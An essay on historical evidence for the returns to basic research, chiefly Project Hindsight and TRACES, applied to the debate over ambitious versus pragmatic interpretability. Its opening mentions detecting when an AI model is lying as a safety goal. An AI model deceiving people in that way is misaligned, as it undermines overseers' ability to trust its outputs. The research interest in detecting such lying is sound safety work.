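# Evidence on the returns to curiosity-driven basic research, and what it implies for ambitious interpretability

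## Basic research, its returns, and the dispute over interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal parts of neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, to learn how they compute their outputs. An automatic training process sets a network's internal numbers, so the engineers who build it usually cannot say why it gives the answers it does. Since late 2025, researchers in the field have disagreed publicly about what to aim for. Some pursue ambitious interpretability, the attempt to understand fully or almost fully how networks work. Others pursue pragmatic interpretability, choosing problems for their direct use in AI safety, such as detecting when a model is lying, and checking their progress on measurable tasks.

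Some defenders of ambitious interpretability appeal to the history of science. When Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called for pragmatism, Bau (2025) replied in *In Defense of Curiosity* with the story of Galileo, who had no practical reason to point a telescope at the sky. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues partly that research means making "big bets with big payoffs". Such arguments draw on an older idea that basic understanding deserves funding before anyone can name a use for it, because it has benefits nobody can foresee.

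Governments and economists have been trying to test that idea since the 1960s. They have traced finished weapons and drugs back to the research behind them, followed grants forward to see what they produced, surveyed firms, and fitted equations to productivity figures. Almost none of this work concerns AI, but an appeal to history has to rest on it. It needs careful reading because studies can mean different things by "basic research".

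### What counts as basic research

The standard definitions of basic research, applied research and experimental development come from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a set of guidelines for collecting statistics on research and development. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to gain new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but with a specific practical aim. Experimental development draws on research and practical experience to make new products or processes, or to improve old ones. For example, studying why current passes more easily one way than the other through certain crystals is basic research. Searching for a crystal that would work as a switch is applied research, and making the switch last ten years in a telephone exchange is development.

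The manual further divides basic research into pure and oriented. Researchers do pure basic research to advance knowledge, without seeking economic or social benefits. They do oriented basic research expecting it to supply a broad base of knowledge for recognised or expected problems. The OECD gives the example of research on energy-saving technologies that has a clear direction but no specific use in view. By these definitions, ambitious interpretability is oriented basic research when it is done to make AI safer, and pure basic research when it is done to learn what thinking is, as Bau recommends.

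The US Department of Defense's *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) traced twenty weapon systems and pieces of military equipment back to their origins in research. It distinguished "directed" basic research, done to solve a specific assigned problem, from "undirected" basic research, done to expand the frontiers of scientific knowledge. Directed research in this sense is narrower than the OECD's oriented research, and a statistician following the Frascati manual would probably classify much of Hindsight's directed basic research as applied research. A result about "basic research" in one study may therefore not carry over to another.

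Much of the trouble comes from sorting research by motive, since a project can have several. Suppose a navy pays a physicist to study how sound travels under water. The physicist wants to settle a question in wave theory, and so would call the project pure basic research. The navy has no particular device in mind but expects to need better listening equipment someday, so its budget office classifies the project as oriented basic research. The work consists of measuring the speed of sound at various depths in one strait where foreign submarines pass, so a reviewer who saw only the data would call it applied.

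Nobody in the example is mistaken, because what counts as basic in one setting may count as applied in another, as Hoffman observes of research scientists. Calvert (2004), in *The Idea of ‘Basic Research’ in Language and Practice*, drew on interviews with British and American scientists and policy-makers and found six definitions in use. In a later paper based on interviews with 49 people, summarised in Science|Business' *Yes, but what do you mean by basic research?*, she concluded that scientists and policy-makers use the term's meanings selectively to protect their interests and ideals. When a survey asks firms or laboratories how much basic research they do, their answers may therefore depend on which meaning they choose.

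### Bush and the linear model

The modern case for public funding of basic research goes back to Vannevar Bush, an engineer who directed the US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War. His report to President Truman, *Science—the Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), called basic research "scientific capital", a fund on which all new products and processes must draw, and "the pacemaker of technological progress". Bush wrote that nobody could accurately predict the results of any one investigation, but it was statistically certain that some fraction of them would lead to highly useful discoveries. He argued that industry would readily apply new knowledge but would not pay for enough basic research, because it was "essentially noncommercial in nature". He therefore proposed a federal programme costing about $10 million at first and perhaps $50 million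 a year after five years. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950. The foundation's second annual report, quoted in Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear*, described a sequence from basic research to applied research to development, with each stage dependent on the one before. This is known as the linear, or pipeline, model of innovation.

Few specialists now accept the linear model as a description of how innovation happens. In *Lessons from DARPA for Innovating in Defense Legacy Sectors*, Bonvillian, who credits the pipeline model to Bush, notes that technology has influenced science as well as the other way around. Radar is an example of both. According to the Manhattan Institute's *The Science Before the War*, Arnold Wilkins got the idea of locating aircraft by radio after he heard British postal workers complain that passing planes disturbed their transmissions.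 But radio itself depended on the work of James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz on electromagnetic waves decades earlier. The OECD warns that the order of its three categories implies no sequence, since development can inform basic research and basic research can lead straight to a product. UNU-MERIT's *The Linear Model of Innovation* reports the view of Benoît Godin, a scholar of science policy, that official statistics, which still sort spending into the same three categories, are one of the main reasons the linear model has survived.

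The objection matters for measuring returns. If knowledge flowed only from research to products, an analyst could trace a product back to the original research and credit it. Since knowledge flows both ways, dividing the credit for radar between Hertz and the post office is a matter of judgement.

Bush wrote that basic research "is performed without thought of practical ends". In *Completing the Bush Model*, Stokes argues that a great many readers mistook this remark about motive for a definition, and so came to see understanding and use as conflicting goals. On his reading, Bush defined basic research by its content, as the search for more general laws of nature. Stokes proposed asking separately whether a project seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use inspire it. Louis Pasteur's work on microbes meets both criteria, so it doesn't fit on a single scale from basic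 to applied. According to *The Origins of “Basic Research”*, the phrase has lasted partly because it is ambiguous. Many scientists take it to mean work without regard to application, while policy makers take it to mean work that leads to growth and jobs.

### How to measure a return

Suppose a firm spends $1 million on research today, and seven years later the result brings benefits worth $4 million, all at once. The firm earns $1.5 million of this as profit, and the other $2.5 million goes to rivals who copy the idea and customers who pay lower prices. The gain to whoever paid for the research is the private return, and the gain to everyone, including the firm, is the social return. The $2.5 million that goes to others is a spillover. The seven years between the research and its first practical use are the lag.

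To express such a project as a yearly rate, economists often use the internal rate of return. This is the value of r that solves

Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ = 0

where Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, and the sum runs over all the years of the project. Dividing by (1 + r)ᵗ is called discounting. It shrinks later sums relative to earlier ones, because money in hand today could earn something in the meantime. With one cost now and one benefit after T years, the solution is simply the ratio of benefit to cost, raised to the power 1/T, minus one. For the $4 million that is 4^(1/7) − 1, a social return of about 22 percent a year. For the firm's $1.5 million it is about 6 percent. A firm that could earn 7 percent elsewhere would turn down a project that is an excellent one for society.

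If the same $4 million arrives after 25 years instead of seven, the social return drops to 4^(1/25) − 1, or about 5.7 percent a year, even though the discovery is just as useful. To match the faster project's 22 percent, the original $1 million would have to bring in about $141 million in year 25.

The same comparison can start from a fixed discount rate. At 7 percent, $4 million in seven years is worth about $2.5 million today, well above the cost. In 25 years it is worth about $740,000, and the project loses money. At 3 percent, the 25-year project is worth $1.9 million, which is more than it costs. So two officials who agree on every fact about a piece of research can still disagree about whether to fund it if they use different discount rates.

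Lags this long do occur. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering found that results of directed basic research reached weapon systems after about nine years, while some results of undirected research took 20 years or more. The Manhattan Institute essay gives an example of a longer lag. George Boole published his algebra of logic in 1847, and Claude Shannon showed in 1937 that it could describe electrical switching circuits, the principle behind digital computers. Discounting at 7 percent over those 90 years divides a benefit by about 440. Because the lag affects the estimated return so strongly, a study that assumes a lag without measuring it is assuming much of its result.

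### Four claims about the payoff

People who say that basic research has good returns may mean that it sometimes has huge returns, that its average return is high, that additional spending on it would have a high return, or that its returns are higher than those of directed research. Evidence for one of these claims may be no evidence for another.

Suppose a funder backs ten undirected projects at $1 million each. Nine produce nothing, and the tenth brings in $40 million after seven years. The tenth project alone returned 69 percent a year, which is enough to show that basic research sometimes pays hugely. The return on all the money spent was 22 percent a year, because the nine failures cost money too. With 39 failures instead of nine, the funder would only have broken even, but an account of the successful project would be exactly the same.

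A government deciding whether to raise a research budget needs to know the marginal return, which is the return on the extra money. A study that compares all the benefits with all the costs gives the average return, and even a reliable average can differ from the marginal return. Suppose the funder has already picked the ten best proposals, and an eleventh, also at $1 million, will yield nothing. Funding it lowers the average return only from about 22 to about 20 percent, but the extra $1 million is entirely lost. The marginal return can also be higher than the average, since a field short of money may have good proposals that nobody has funded.

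Finally, suppose that $10 million of directed research would have brought $60 million over the same seven years, a return of 29 percent a year. Undirected research would then be the worse investment, even though it pays well. The dispute over interpretability involves a similar comparison. A researcher who spends a year trying to understand a network completely cannot spend that year on a safety problem with a known use, so the useful figure would be the difference in benefit between one more year of each.

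Bush's remark about "some fraction" of investigations supports only the claim that basic research sometimes leads to useful results, because he did not say how large the fraction was. The Manhattan Institute essay draws a stronger conclusion from similar evidence. It shows in some detail that the atomic bomb, the computer and radar all depended on earlier research that nobody had aimed at those uses, and it concludes that the United States needs a robust programme of undirected science and that shrinking budgets may endanger future breakthroughs. The three histories are an effective reply to the critic Daniel Sarewitz, who called Bush's claim that curiosity-driven research leads to new technology a "bald-faced but beautiful lie". They are much weaker as an argument about budgets, because the essay starts from three inventions already known to have succeeded. Galileo's telescope has the same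 weakness as evidence. Estimating an average return would also require knowing what the other physicists, logicians and astronomers of the time cost, and what came of their work.

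## Project Hindsight: tracing weapons back to research

Between 1945 and 1963 the US Defense Department spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology. By the mid-1960s some critics argued that NASA and the National Science Foundation would produce much of the knowledge anyway. Others thought that basic research was already yielding information faster than engineers could use it, or that parts of the department's programme were near the point where more money would add little. In July 1965 Harold Brown, the department's Director of Defense Research and Engineering, ordered a study to find out which ways of running research led to results that weapon designers used, and how much of the improvement in new weapons came from research the department had paid for.

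Project Hindsight was a tracing study, which means it worked back from finished innovations. Colonel Raymond Isenson of the US Army directed it and wrote the final report, which the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering published in October 1969. The report used data collected before July 1967.

### From a weapon to its research events

Isenson worked backward because researchers, especially basic researchers, seldom learn all the ways others use their results. His 20 systems included a howitzer, two sea mines, the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft, a night-vision scope and a navigation satellite. He chose them to cover the main kinds of military equipment and, where he could, picked ones with a predecessor that did roughly the same job.

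For most systems, a team of the department's scientists and engineers went through the design component by component, looking for science or technology that the system's predecessor lacked. They asked the engineers who had developed the weapon where each new idea came from, then asked the people those engineers named, and so on until they reached the originator.

Project Hindsight counted research events, or "RXD Events", short for research or exploratory development. Each event began with a novel idea, included the work that tested it, and ended when someone first showed that the idea was feasible. The work qualified only if the people doing it knew that it might fail. For the M-102 howitzer, the events included producing better steel and welding aluminium.

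Isenson classed an event as science if it was a theoretical or experimental study of natural phenomena. He classed it as technology if it produced a new material, device or technique, or measurements that a designer needed. He went by the nature of the work, so a university physicist's project could count as technology. He also divided science by motive into directed and undirected research, though he acknowledged that his definitions were arbitrary and described only the ends of a spectrum.

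Each team had about three months, and none thought it had found everything. Coverage ranged from an estimated 20 percent of the events behind the C-141A transport aircraft to over 95 percent of those behind the mines. Isenson estimated at one point that the teams had documented a third to a half of the events they might have found. Elsewhere he estimated that they had missed 400 to 1,000, which would mean they had documented 42 to 64 percent.

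### What the teams found

The teams documented 710 events. Isenson classed 91 percent of them as technology and 9 percent (about 64) as science. His breakdown by motive was as follows:

| Kind of event | Share of all events |
|---|---|
| Technology for a weapon system at the concept or advanced development stage | 41% |
| Technology for a general military need, such as better rocket propellants | 27% |
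| Technology for a system already in engineering development | 20% |
| Technology without a defence purpose | 3% |
| Directed science, Defense Department | 7% |
| Directed science, other | 2% |
| Undirected science | 0.2% |

In his text, Isenson put the undirected share at less than a third of 1 percent, slightly above the table's figure. Either figure amounts to at most two of the 710 events.

The needs of a specific weapon system prompted 61 percent of the events. In 85 percent, the problem came from outside the research group, but the researchers usually devised the solution themselves. They were called in to make someone else's solution work in fewer than 5 percent of events.

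Recent science mostly explained things that engineers were already using. For instance, noise from torpedo propellers led scientists to study cavitation, the formation of bubbles in fast-moving water, and engineers used the results to design quieter propellers. Isenson found only two cases where recent science suggested a fundamentally different way of reaching an objective. They were the transistor, together with other solid-state devices, and the thermal battery.

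Four bodies of scientific work mattered to an especially large number of systems: information and filter theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistor technology. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon project, but the people who guided it knew in detail what problems design engineers faced. It was closer to what the OECD calls oriented basic research than to either purely curiosity-driven research or commissioned work.

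Isenson put the department's share of the useful work at 94 percent (95 percent in the preface), counting 85 percent that it funded directly and 9 percent that defence contractors funded. Other agencies and industry had spent about $6 billion over the same period, compared with the department's $10 billion, so he concluded that the department could not rely on others to do its research. The 94 percent may be somewhat too high, because the investigators worked for the department and found more events where they could easily reach the people involved. Those people were probably easier to reach in military laboratories and contractors' plants than elsewhere.

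None of these figures measures the return on investment in research. Isenson had hoped to build an index of the value of research against its cost, but he reported that nobody had yet managed it. Credit was hard to divide because one advance might appear in many weapons, and the advances within a weapon worked only in combination. He believed that the savings exceeded the cost of the research by orders of magnitude, but the count of events cannot confirm this because it records only where the ideas used in the weapons came from.

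### The cutoff date

The teams limited how far back they traced ideas. If a weapon's predecessor had used a cruder version of some technology, they went back only to the predecessor's development, generally after 1945. If the technology was new, they stopped at about 1945. For science, however, Isenson accepted some events from as early as 1935.

These limits matter because undirected research could take 20 years or more to reach a weapon. Development of the Bullpup missile began in 1954, so investigators could record lags of at most about nine years for technology and 19 for science. For the C-141A, begun in 1961, the limits were about 16 and 26 years. Undirected research with a lag of 20 years or more could not have appeared in Bullpup's history, and it could appear in the C-141A's only if it was done between 1935 and about 1941. The median lag of nine years for directed research is probably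 too low as well, because the longest lags fell outside the period studied.

The cutoff also excluded the older science that all the weapons used. Isenson's teams traced fewer than 16 percent of the technology events to science done since 1935. The rest applied nineteenth-century theory, came from empirical research, or needed no scientific explanation. Isenson remarked that the uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Ohm's law in these systems would far outnumber the recent events. He also thought it hardly likely that people "unversed in wave mechanics" could have invented the transistor, and wave mechanics dates from the 1920s, before even the relaxed cutoff.

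An earlier starting date would not have solved the whole problem. Bastress, Bovarnick and colleagues (1965), in *Management Factors Affecting Research and Exploratory Development*, carried out one of Hindsight's pilot studies for the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. They identified 87 events, mostly from the histories of six weapons, and classed only 11 as research. They thought one reason was that basic knowledge had already passed into textbooks, so innovators usually did not know which results they were using or who had produced them. Investigators who ask people where they got an idea will therefore tend to trace it back only as far as a textbook.

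The choice of weapons pushed the results in the same direction, because comparing each system with an earlier one for the same job favours gradual improvement. Isenson found that no single event or handful of events accounted for much of a typical weapon's advantage over its predecessor. But he doubted this would hold for the first atomic bomb, which apparently depended on a small number of very significant events involving Einstein, Fermi and a few other physicists.

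The cutoff was reasonable for Brown's purposes, because the department had spent very little on research before the war and he wanted to know what the recent money had bought. Someone asking whether undirected research leads to useful results needs a longer period, because much of the research old enough to have done so took place before 1945.

### Equal weight for every event

Isenson gave every event the same weight. He argued that a transistor would be of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors were large and leaky and the power came from lead storage batteries. Because each advance depends on the others, he concluded that all the events used in a single weapon have "essentially equal value". Bastress and colleagues had noticed a similar dependence in the Mark 46 torpedo. Its guidance system could search quickly, but this was useful only because advances in its fuel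 and motor had made the torpedo fast.

The argument shows that all the advances were necessary, but not that they were equally valuable. Suppose a guidance computer needs ten advances to work. Nine are improvements that any competent supplier could have made within a year, but nobody knows another way to do the job of the tenth. A count of events gives all ten equal credit, even though the computer would arrive a year late without one of the nine and might not arrive for a decade without the tenth.

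Isenson's claim also applies only within a single weapon, whereas his percentages combine all 20. Each event adds one to the total of 710, no matter how many weapons used it. He believed that over 80 percent of the events had contributed to at least three applications outside the study, but an advance used in 30 weapons would still count the same as one used in three, and civilian uses are not counted.

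Counting every event equally probably understates the contribution of science. Bastress and colleagues examined several hundred ideas and considered only two major breakthroughs: the transistor, and a high-temperature shock tube that led to advances in the study of gases. Both were research events, although research made up only about an eighth of the events they listed. Isenson himself wrote that basic research seldom led directly to a weapon, but that its value was "comparatively great" when it did, citing solid-state electronics and nuclear weapons.

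The undirected share also depended heavily on how Isenson classified the transistor. It accounted for eight events, and he classed them all as directed because the researchers worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which he described as "obviously applications oriented". If he had classed all eight as undirected, the undirected share would still have been small, but it would have risen about fivefold, from about 0.3 to 1.4 percent of all events and from about 3 to 16 percent of the science events.

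### Two events against the money spent

Two events out of 710 would be a respectable result if undirected research had received only a tiny part of the budget. The department's research budget was roughly a third of its exploratory development budget, so research received about a quarter of the two combined. If useful events had been proportional to spending, about 25 percent would have been science, instead of 9 percent. Isenson suggested that much of what the department funded as research was really technology.

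Undirected research accounted for 0.3 percent of the events, so by the same reasoning it would have broken even if it had received 0.3 percent of the combined budget, or about 1.2 percent of the research budget. In fiscal year 1966, when the combined budget was $1.39 billion, that would have been about $4 million. If the department spent more than this share on undirected research, each dollar of that spending led to fewer events than the average dollar did. Isenson wrote that the department sponsored relatively little undirected research, but the journalist Daniel Greenberg, writing in *Science* in 1966, called its support for such work huge.

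Isenson's figures for universities suggest that the yield per dollar was low. Some universities ran separate science and technology centres, such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory at the California Institute of Technology. These centres received less than a quarter of the money for university research but produced about half of the universities' events, roughly three times as many per dollar as the rest of university research. About half of the remaining events also came from projects with a recognisable practical mission.

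But much of the money was too recent to have had its full effect. The department's research spending rose from about $115 million a year at the start of the period to $1.5 billion in 1963. If spending grew at a steady rate, over 70 percent of the $10 billion was spent after 1955. Undirected research begun in 1956 with a lag of 20 years would have contributed to a weapon in 1976, seven years after the final report. Directed research with a lag of nine years had a much better chance of being counted. So the comparison shows that undirected research produced few weapon improvements quickly, but not how many it eventually produced.

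The undirected share is also sensitive to small errors because it is based on two events. If only seven of the 710 events were wrongly classed as directed, the true share would be more than four times the reported one. The teams established motives from people's memories of work that was in some cases 20 years old. After the teams had chosen the events, Isenson reviewed the list and rejected another 2 to 3 percent, roughly 15 to 20 events. He expected a further independent review to give somewhat different results.

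### Training, instruments and the long run

Isenson thought that undirected research benefited the department mainly by training the scientists and engineers who later did the directed work. His teams identified 1,295 people who had contributed to events, and about nine in ten of those whose backgrounds he knew had a degree in science or engineering. Engineers tended to do their most productive work 10 to 15 years after graduating and relied mainly on the science they had learned as undergraduates. A discovery could therefore contribute to a weapon through what engineers had been taught, without the teams finding an event to record.

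To support the point about training, Isenson looked at the 23 universities that received the most research money from the department. They awarded about 25 percent of American doctorates in the physical sciences and engineering, but about 50 percent of the doctorates held by contributors. These figures fit the view that research universities train useful engineers, but they do not isolate the effect of undirected research. Isenson conceded that the better students may have preferred these universities, which were generally larger and better known. The department's grants also paid for directed research, and he attributed part of the pattern to students who had specialised in military problems.

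Undirected research also produced useful instruments. To observe every aspect of a phenomenon, scientists built unusually precise equipment that applied scientists and engineers later adopted. Isenson suspected that data from students' theses also ended up in engineering handbooks, though he had not yet established this.

He wrote that undirected research had been "of immense value" over 50 years or more, because nuclear energy, modern communications and the electrical and chemical industries could scarcely have developed without basic physical science. He based this judgement on general history, and his teams had not traced any of those industries, so it has the same standing as the stories of radar and the computer that other defenders of basic research tell.

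Hindsight also produced some evidence against relying on experts to pick the most promising work. Isenson examined a sample of the events more closely and found that the researchers' peers had disagreed sharply about the approach that eventually proved useful. In each case the successful researcher broke away from the group and found new funding. Isenson concluded that every field needs several independent sources of money. His findings agree with Bush's view that nobody can predict the result of a particular investigation, and suggest that this holds even when researchers have a practical problem in mind, as nearly all of Hindsight's did.

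### The dispute over the findings

The argument about Hindsight began before the department released any results. According to Greenberg, a draft circulated among federal agencies in 1966, and officials at the National Science Foundation and the Office of Science and Technology worried about the return it attributed to the department's spending on basic research. The draft concluded that recent undirected research had contributed very little to the weapons studied. The released version concluded that recent scientific research had contributed most when it was oriented. The two statements are compatible, but the second leaves out how small the undirected contribution was. Isenson included that figure in the 1969 report.

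Scientists were more sensitive to the study because growth in federal support for university physics was slowing, from about 15 percent a year to 10 percent. *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* (*Physics Today*, 1967) reported that several scientists had attacked the study and its interpreters as misleading and short-sighted. Some of those interpreters had treated "basic" and "undirected" as the same thing. This is a serious misreading because Hindsight's science events included directed basic research, and leaving it out reduces the contribution credited to basic research from as much as 9 percent to 0.3 percent.

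Officials in Washington told *Physics Today* that they did not understand the fuss. Isenson and Chalmers Sherwin, the former defence official who oversaw the project, had excluded prewar research. They had also excluded the general knowledge that scientists and engineers draw on, which they planned to study next. Isenson summarised their finding modestly, saying that research is more likely to be used when the researcher is in touch with the person who has the problem.

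Even this modest claim goes beyond the data. Testing whether contact makes research more likely to be used requires knowing how often researchers had such contact and their results still went unused. Isenson studied only successful research, as he stated plainly, and Bastress and colleagues had no comparison group of failures either. If 85 percent of all the department's projects began with a problem from outside the group, finding the same 85 percent among the successes would mean such projects did no better than others. Isenson nevertheless assumed that other ways of managing research had failed more often.

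Some federal research officials saw Hindsight as a pioneering attempt and considered using its methods on basic research. The National Science Foundation later sponsored its own tracing study, TRACES, which followed civilian innovations back over a much longer period.

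## TRACES: tracing civilian innovations over a longer period

The National Science Foundation pays mainly for undirected research, so it had reason to worry about Hindsight's finding that such research supplied only 0.3 percent of the events behind new weapons. In fiscal year 1968 it hired the IIT Research Institute, a contract research organisation in Chicago, to do another tracing study. The foundation explained in its *Eighteenth Annual Report for the Fiscal Year Ended June 30, 1968* (1968) that people recognised the role of basic research in modern technology but had seldom studied it in detail. The institute was to trace the connections between finished products and the "broad underlying base of fundamental research" beneath them, a brief that assumed such a base existed.

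Federal support for science at universities grew by about 18 percent a year between 1963 and 1966, but by only 6 percent in fiscal year 1967 and an estimated 3 percent in 1968. In July 1968 Congress gave the foundation the power to fund applied research, and its director, Leland Haworth, wrote that the foundation did not intend to do so at the expense of fundamental science. The institute's researchers worked closely with the foundation's staff and wrote their report partly as an answer to Hindsight. None of this makes their findings wrong, and Isenson also worked for the department whose research he was assessing, but each study reached a conclusion that suited its sponsor.

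### Five innovations and their histories

The IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers the oral contraceptive, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites and matrix isolation. Magnetic ferrites are ceramics that early computers used to store data. Matrix isolation is a technique for studying short-lived molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas.

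For each innovation, a team listed the key events in research and development that led to it and charted the connections between them. The earliest events date from the 1850s, and every chart ends when the innovation first came into use. The IIT Research Institute also issued a second volume of working papers with references for the five histories.

The teams sorted the events into three categories:

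- Nonmission research was work motivated by the search for knowledge, "without special regard for its application".
- Mission-oriented research developed information for a specific application, before anyone had built a prototype.
- Development and application meant building prototypes and engineering a particular product or process for the market.

Each team did its own sorting, without rules as detailed as Hindsight's. About 70 percent of the events turned out to be nonmission research, which was at its busiest 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The share of each kind of research already complete at various dates was roughly as follows:

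| Years before the innovation | Nonmission research complete | Mission-oriented research complete |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

Ten years before an innovation, 85 percent or more of the nonmission research behind it was already finished. Usually no one conceived the innovation until shortly after that point, so the people who did that research could hardly have had it in mind. The IIT Research Institute concluded that in all five cases nonmission research "provided the origins" from which later work could advance. It compared such research to capital, a fund of knowledge from which society makes withdrawals, much as Bush had in 1945.

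The Second World War may have distorted the timing. Most of the five innovations came into use in the 1950s or around 1960, so the period shortly before them includes the years when many scientists left their own subjects for military work. That move would have reduced nonmission research and increased mission-oriented research even if the usual lag between science and its uses were much shorter. TRACES acknowledges the war's influence, but we cannot tell how large it was from five innovations from the same few decades.

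The dates also weaken TRACES as an argument for the foundation's budget. Universities, companies and foreign governments had paid for most of the nonmission research before the foundation existed. TRACES is evidence that research without a use in mind can become useful, but it doesn't show whether an extra federal grant would have produced more such research.

### Ferrites, from crystal chemistry to computer memory

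Ferrites are compounds of iron oxide with the oxides of other metals. Like iron, they are strongly magnetic, but they conduct electricity poorly. A rapidly changing magnetic field creates electric currents in an iron core, which waste energy as heat. Ferrites avoid most of this loss, which makes them useful in telephone and radio equipment. Some ferrites, called square-loop ferrites, can also hold their magnetisation in either of two directions until a strong enough pulse of current reverses it. A small ring of this material can therefore store one binary digit, and early computers kept their data in large grids of such rings.

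TRACES begins its history of ferrites in 1895 with nonmission research in crystal chemistry, the study of how atoms are arranged in crystals. Work on magnetic theory, ceramic materials and telecommunications followed in company and public laboratories in several parts of the world, with gaps of many years between some events. Events were most frequent in the 1930s, when researchers developed square-loop ferrites, "soft" ferrites (which lose their magnetism easily), "hard" ferrites (which keep it) and ferrites for use with microwaves. The history ends in the early 1950s, when computers created a market for ferrites.

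The product came about 55 years after the first event. At a discount rate of 7 percent, a dollar spent in 1895 would have had to bring in about $41 in 1950 to break even. Crystal chemistry had many other uses, so ferrites did not have to earn all of this, but TRACES does not estimate how much they earned.

If Isenson's teams had examined a ferrite memory in a missile's computer for Hindsight, their cutoff dates would have excluded the crystal chemistry of 1895 and much of the work of the 1930s. They would have found mainly the contributions of the engineers who turned a known material into a reliable memory.

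### The two studies side by side

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and its interest | Defense Department, which wanted to know which research had improved its weapons and how to manage it | National Science Foundation, which funds mostly undirected research and wanted to show how innovations depend on it |
| Innovations | 20 weapon systems and pieces of military equipment | Five civilian innovations |
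| How chosen | To cover the main kinds of equipment, preferably with a predecessor for comparison | By hand, as important innovations; all new when introduced |
| Period searched | Generally from 1945, with some science from 1935 | From the 1850s to the innovation's first use |
| Categories | Technology; directed science; undirected science | Nonmission research; mission-oriented research; development and application |
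| Unit counted | A novel idea with the work that first showed it was feasible | A key event in research or development, chosen by each team |
| Result | 0.3% undirected science, 9% science of all kinds | About 70% nonmission research |

The usual explanation for the gap is that TRACES covered a longer period than Hindsight. When the government released Hindsight's first findings, critics wrote to *Science* to complain that 20 years was too short, and economists have often repeated the point. But the timing figures in TRACES allow a rough estimate of how much a 20-year limit would have changed its result.

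Of every 100 TRACES events, 70 are nonmission research. About 70 percent of those took place more than 20 years before the innovation, so a 20-year limit would leave about 21. If the other 30 events were all mission-oriented research, about 19 would remain, and the nonmission share would be 53 percent. If they were all development from the 20 years before the innovation, all 30 would remain, and the nonmission share would be 41 percent. The true figure should lie between the two. Even a ten-year limit would leave a nonmission share of at least 26 percent. The shorter period therefore explains part of the gap between 70 percent and 0.3 percent, but not all of it.

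At most two of the 710 events in Hindsight were undirected. To raise their share to 70 percent, a search further back in time would have to add about 1,650 events, all of them undirected, and find no older technology.

Classification could make nearly as large a difference. TRACES defined mission-oriented research as work for a specific application. Research on better rocket propellants served a general military need but no specific weapon, so a team that read "specific" strictly might have called it nonmission. Hindsight classed 27 percent of its events as technology for a general military need and another 3 percent as technology with no defence purpose. Adding these to all the directed and undirected science gives 39 percent. This count is generous, because propellant research is hardly a search for knowledge for its own sake, but it shows how much depended on each team's reading of the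 definitions. Starting from 39 percent, adding about 730 older nonmission events would raise Hindsight's nonmission share to 70 percent.

The choice of innovations could produce the whole gap by itself, even without differences in period or definitions. Isenson compared each weapon with a predecessor and counted what had changed. The TRACES teams counted only the events that led to the first version of an innovation. Suppose that 100 events lead to the first video recorder, and that 70 of them are nonmission research. Over the next 20 years, engineers improve the recorder through 300 more events, only one of which is undirected research. A study using the TRACES method would report 70 percent. A study that compared the latest recorder with the first one, as Hindsight compared weapons, would report 0.3 percent. Both counts would be accurate, and the share over the recorder's whole history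 would be 18 percent.

The two results are therefore compatible. Hindsight's figure describes improvements to kinds of equipment that mostly existed already, while the TRACES figure describes the origins of new things. Hindsight is more useful for deciding how to make a better torpedo, and TRACES for asking where the next new material like ferrite will come from. However, neither study shows how many other lines of research in 1895 led nowhere.

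### Five hand-picked cases

TRACES had only five cases, and two of them, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are tools for scientists. Such tools are likely to have a lot of science in their history. Zip fasteners and shipping containers, which also changed daily life and trade, probably have less.

The five innovations include a material, a machine, a drug, an instrument and a laboratory method, and nonmission research was important in all of them. This is good evidence that the pattern is not peculiar to one industry. But the institute picked large innovations, and most innovations are small improvements, so the 70 percent figure applies only to these five histories and can't be used to estimate the share for innovation in general.

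The 70 percent share of key events is not an estimate of a return either. The federal government committed about $2.1 billion to basic research in fiscal year 1968, about 13 percent of its estimated $16.2 billion for research and development. Comparing the two percentages doesn't give a return, because the 1968 budget did not pay for research done in the 1930s and the TRACES teams counted only research that had led to a success. They also left out all the engineering after an innovation's introduction, where much of the development money goes.

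The National Science Foundation admitted in its annual report that simple measures of its output had been very difficult to define. One of its contractors had spent two years trying to build a model of the value of individual projects in solid-state physics, and nobody yet knew whether the model was valid. The report also quoted a senator's claim that no American investment in any field had brought higher returns than scientific research. Neither Hindsight nor TRACES could have tested that claim, because neither compared benefits with costs.

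### How far back to look

A tracing study can always go further back. A historian of ferrites could go back to crystal chemistry, then to the atomic theory of matter, and eventually to ancient Greece. Older events are also more likely to be science, because obsolete devices drop out of a product's history once something better replaces them, while laws of physics remain in use. The share of events that count as science therefore depends partly on how far back the investigator goes, and TRACES had no fixed rule for where to stop.

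Going further back also makes it harder to decide how much credit each event deserves. Giving Maxwell's equations full credit in every history would count the same discovery many times, but leaving them out, as Hindsight did, gives them none.

Tracing an innovation back over a long period may even pick up science that its inventors never used. Max Knoll and Ernst Ruska built the first electron microscope in Berlin in 1931. A historian who started from the finished microscope would naturally include Louis de Broglie's 1924 theory that electrons behave like waves, because it explains how sharp the microscope's images can be. But Ruska recalled in his Nobel lecture that he and Knoll had not heard of the theory when they began.

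In 2019 a group of researchers that included a NASA employee reexamined both studies and defended Hindsight's 20-year limit. They noted that the number of events behind Hindsight's weapons falls steadily going back from about five years before development. They argued that the number should have risen towards the 20-year limit if older research had mattered greatly. This is a fair argument about technology, but it is weak evidence about undirected science, because two events of that kind are too few to show a trend. TRACES also suggests that nonmission research peaks 20 to 30 years before an innovation, so the number of events could fall throughout Hindsight's 20-year period and still rise further back.

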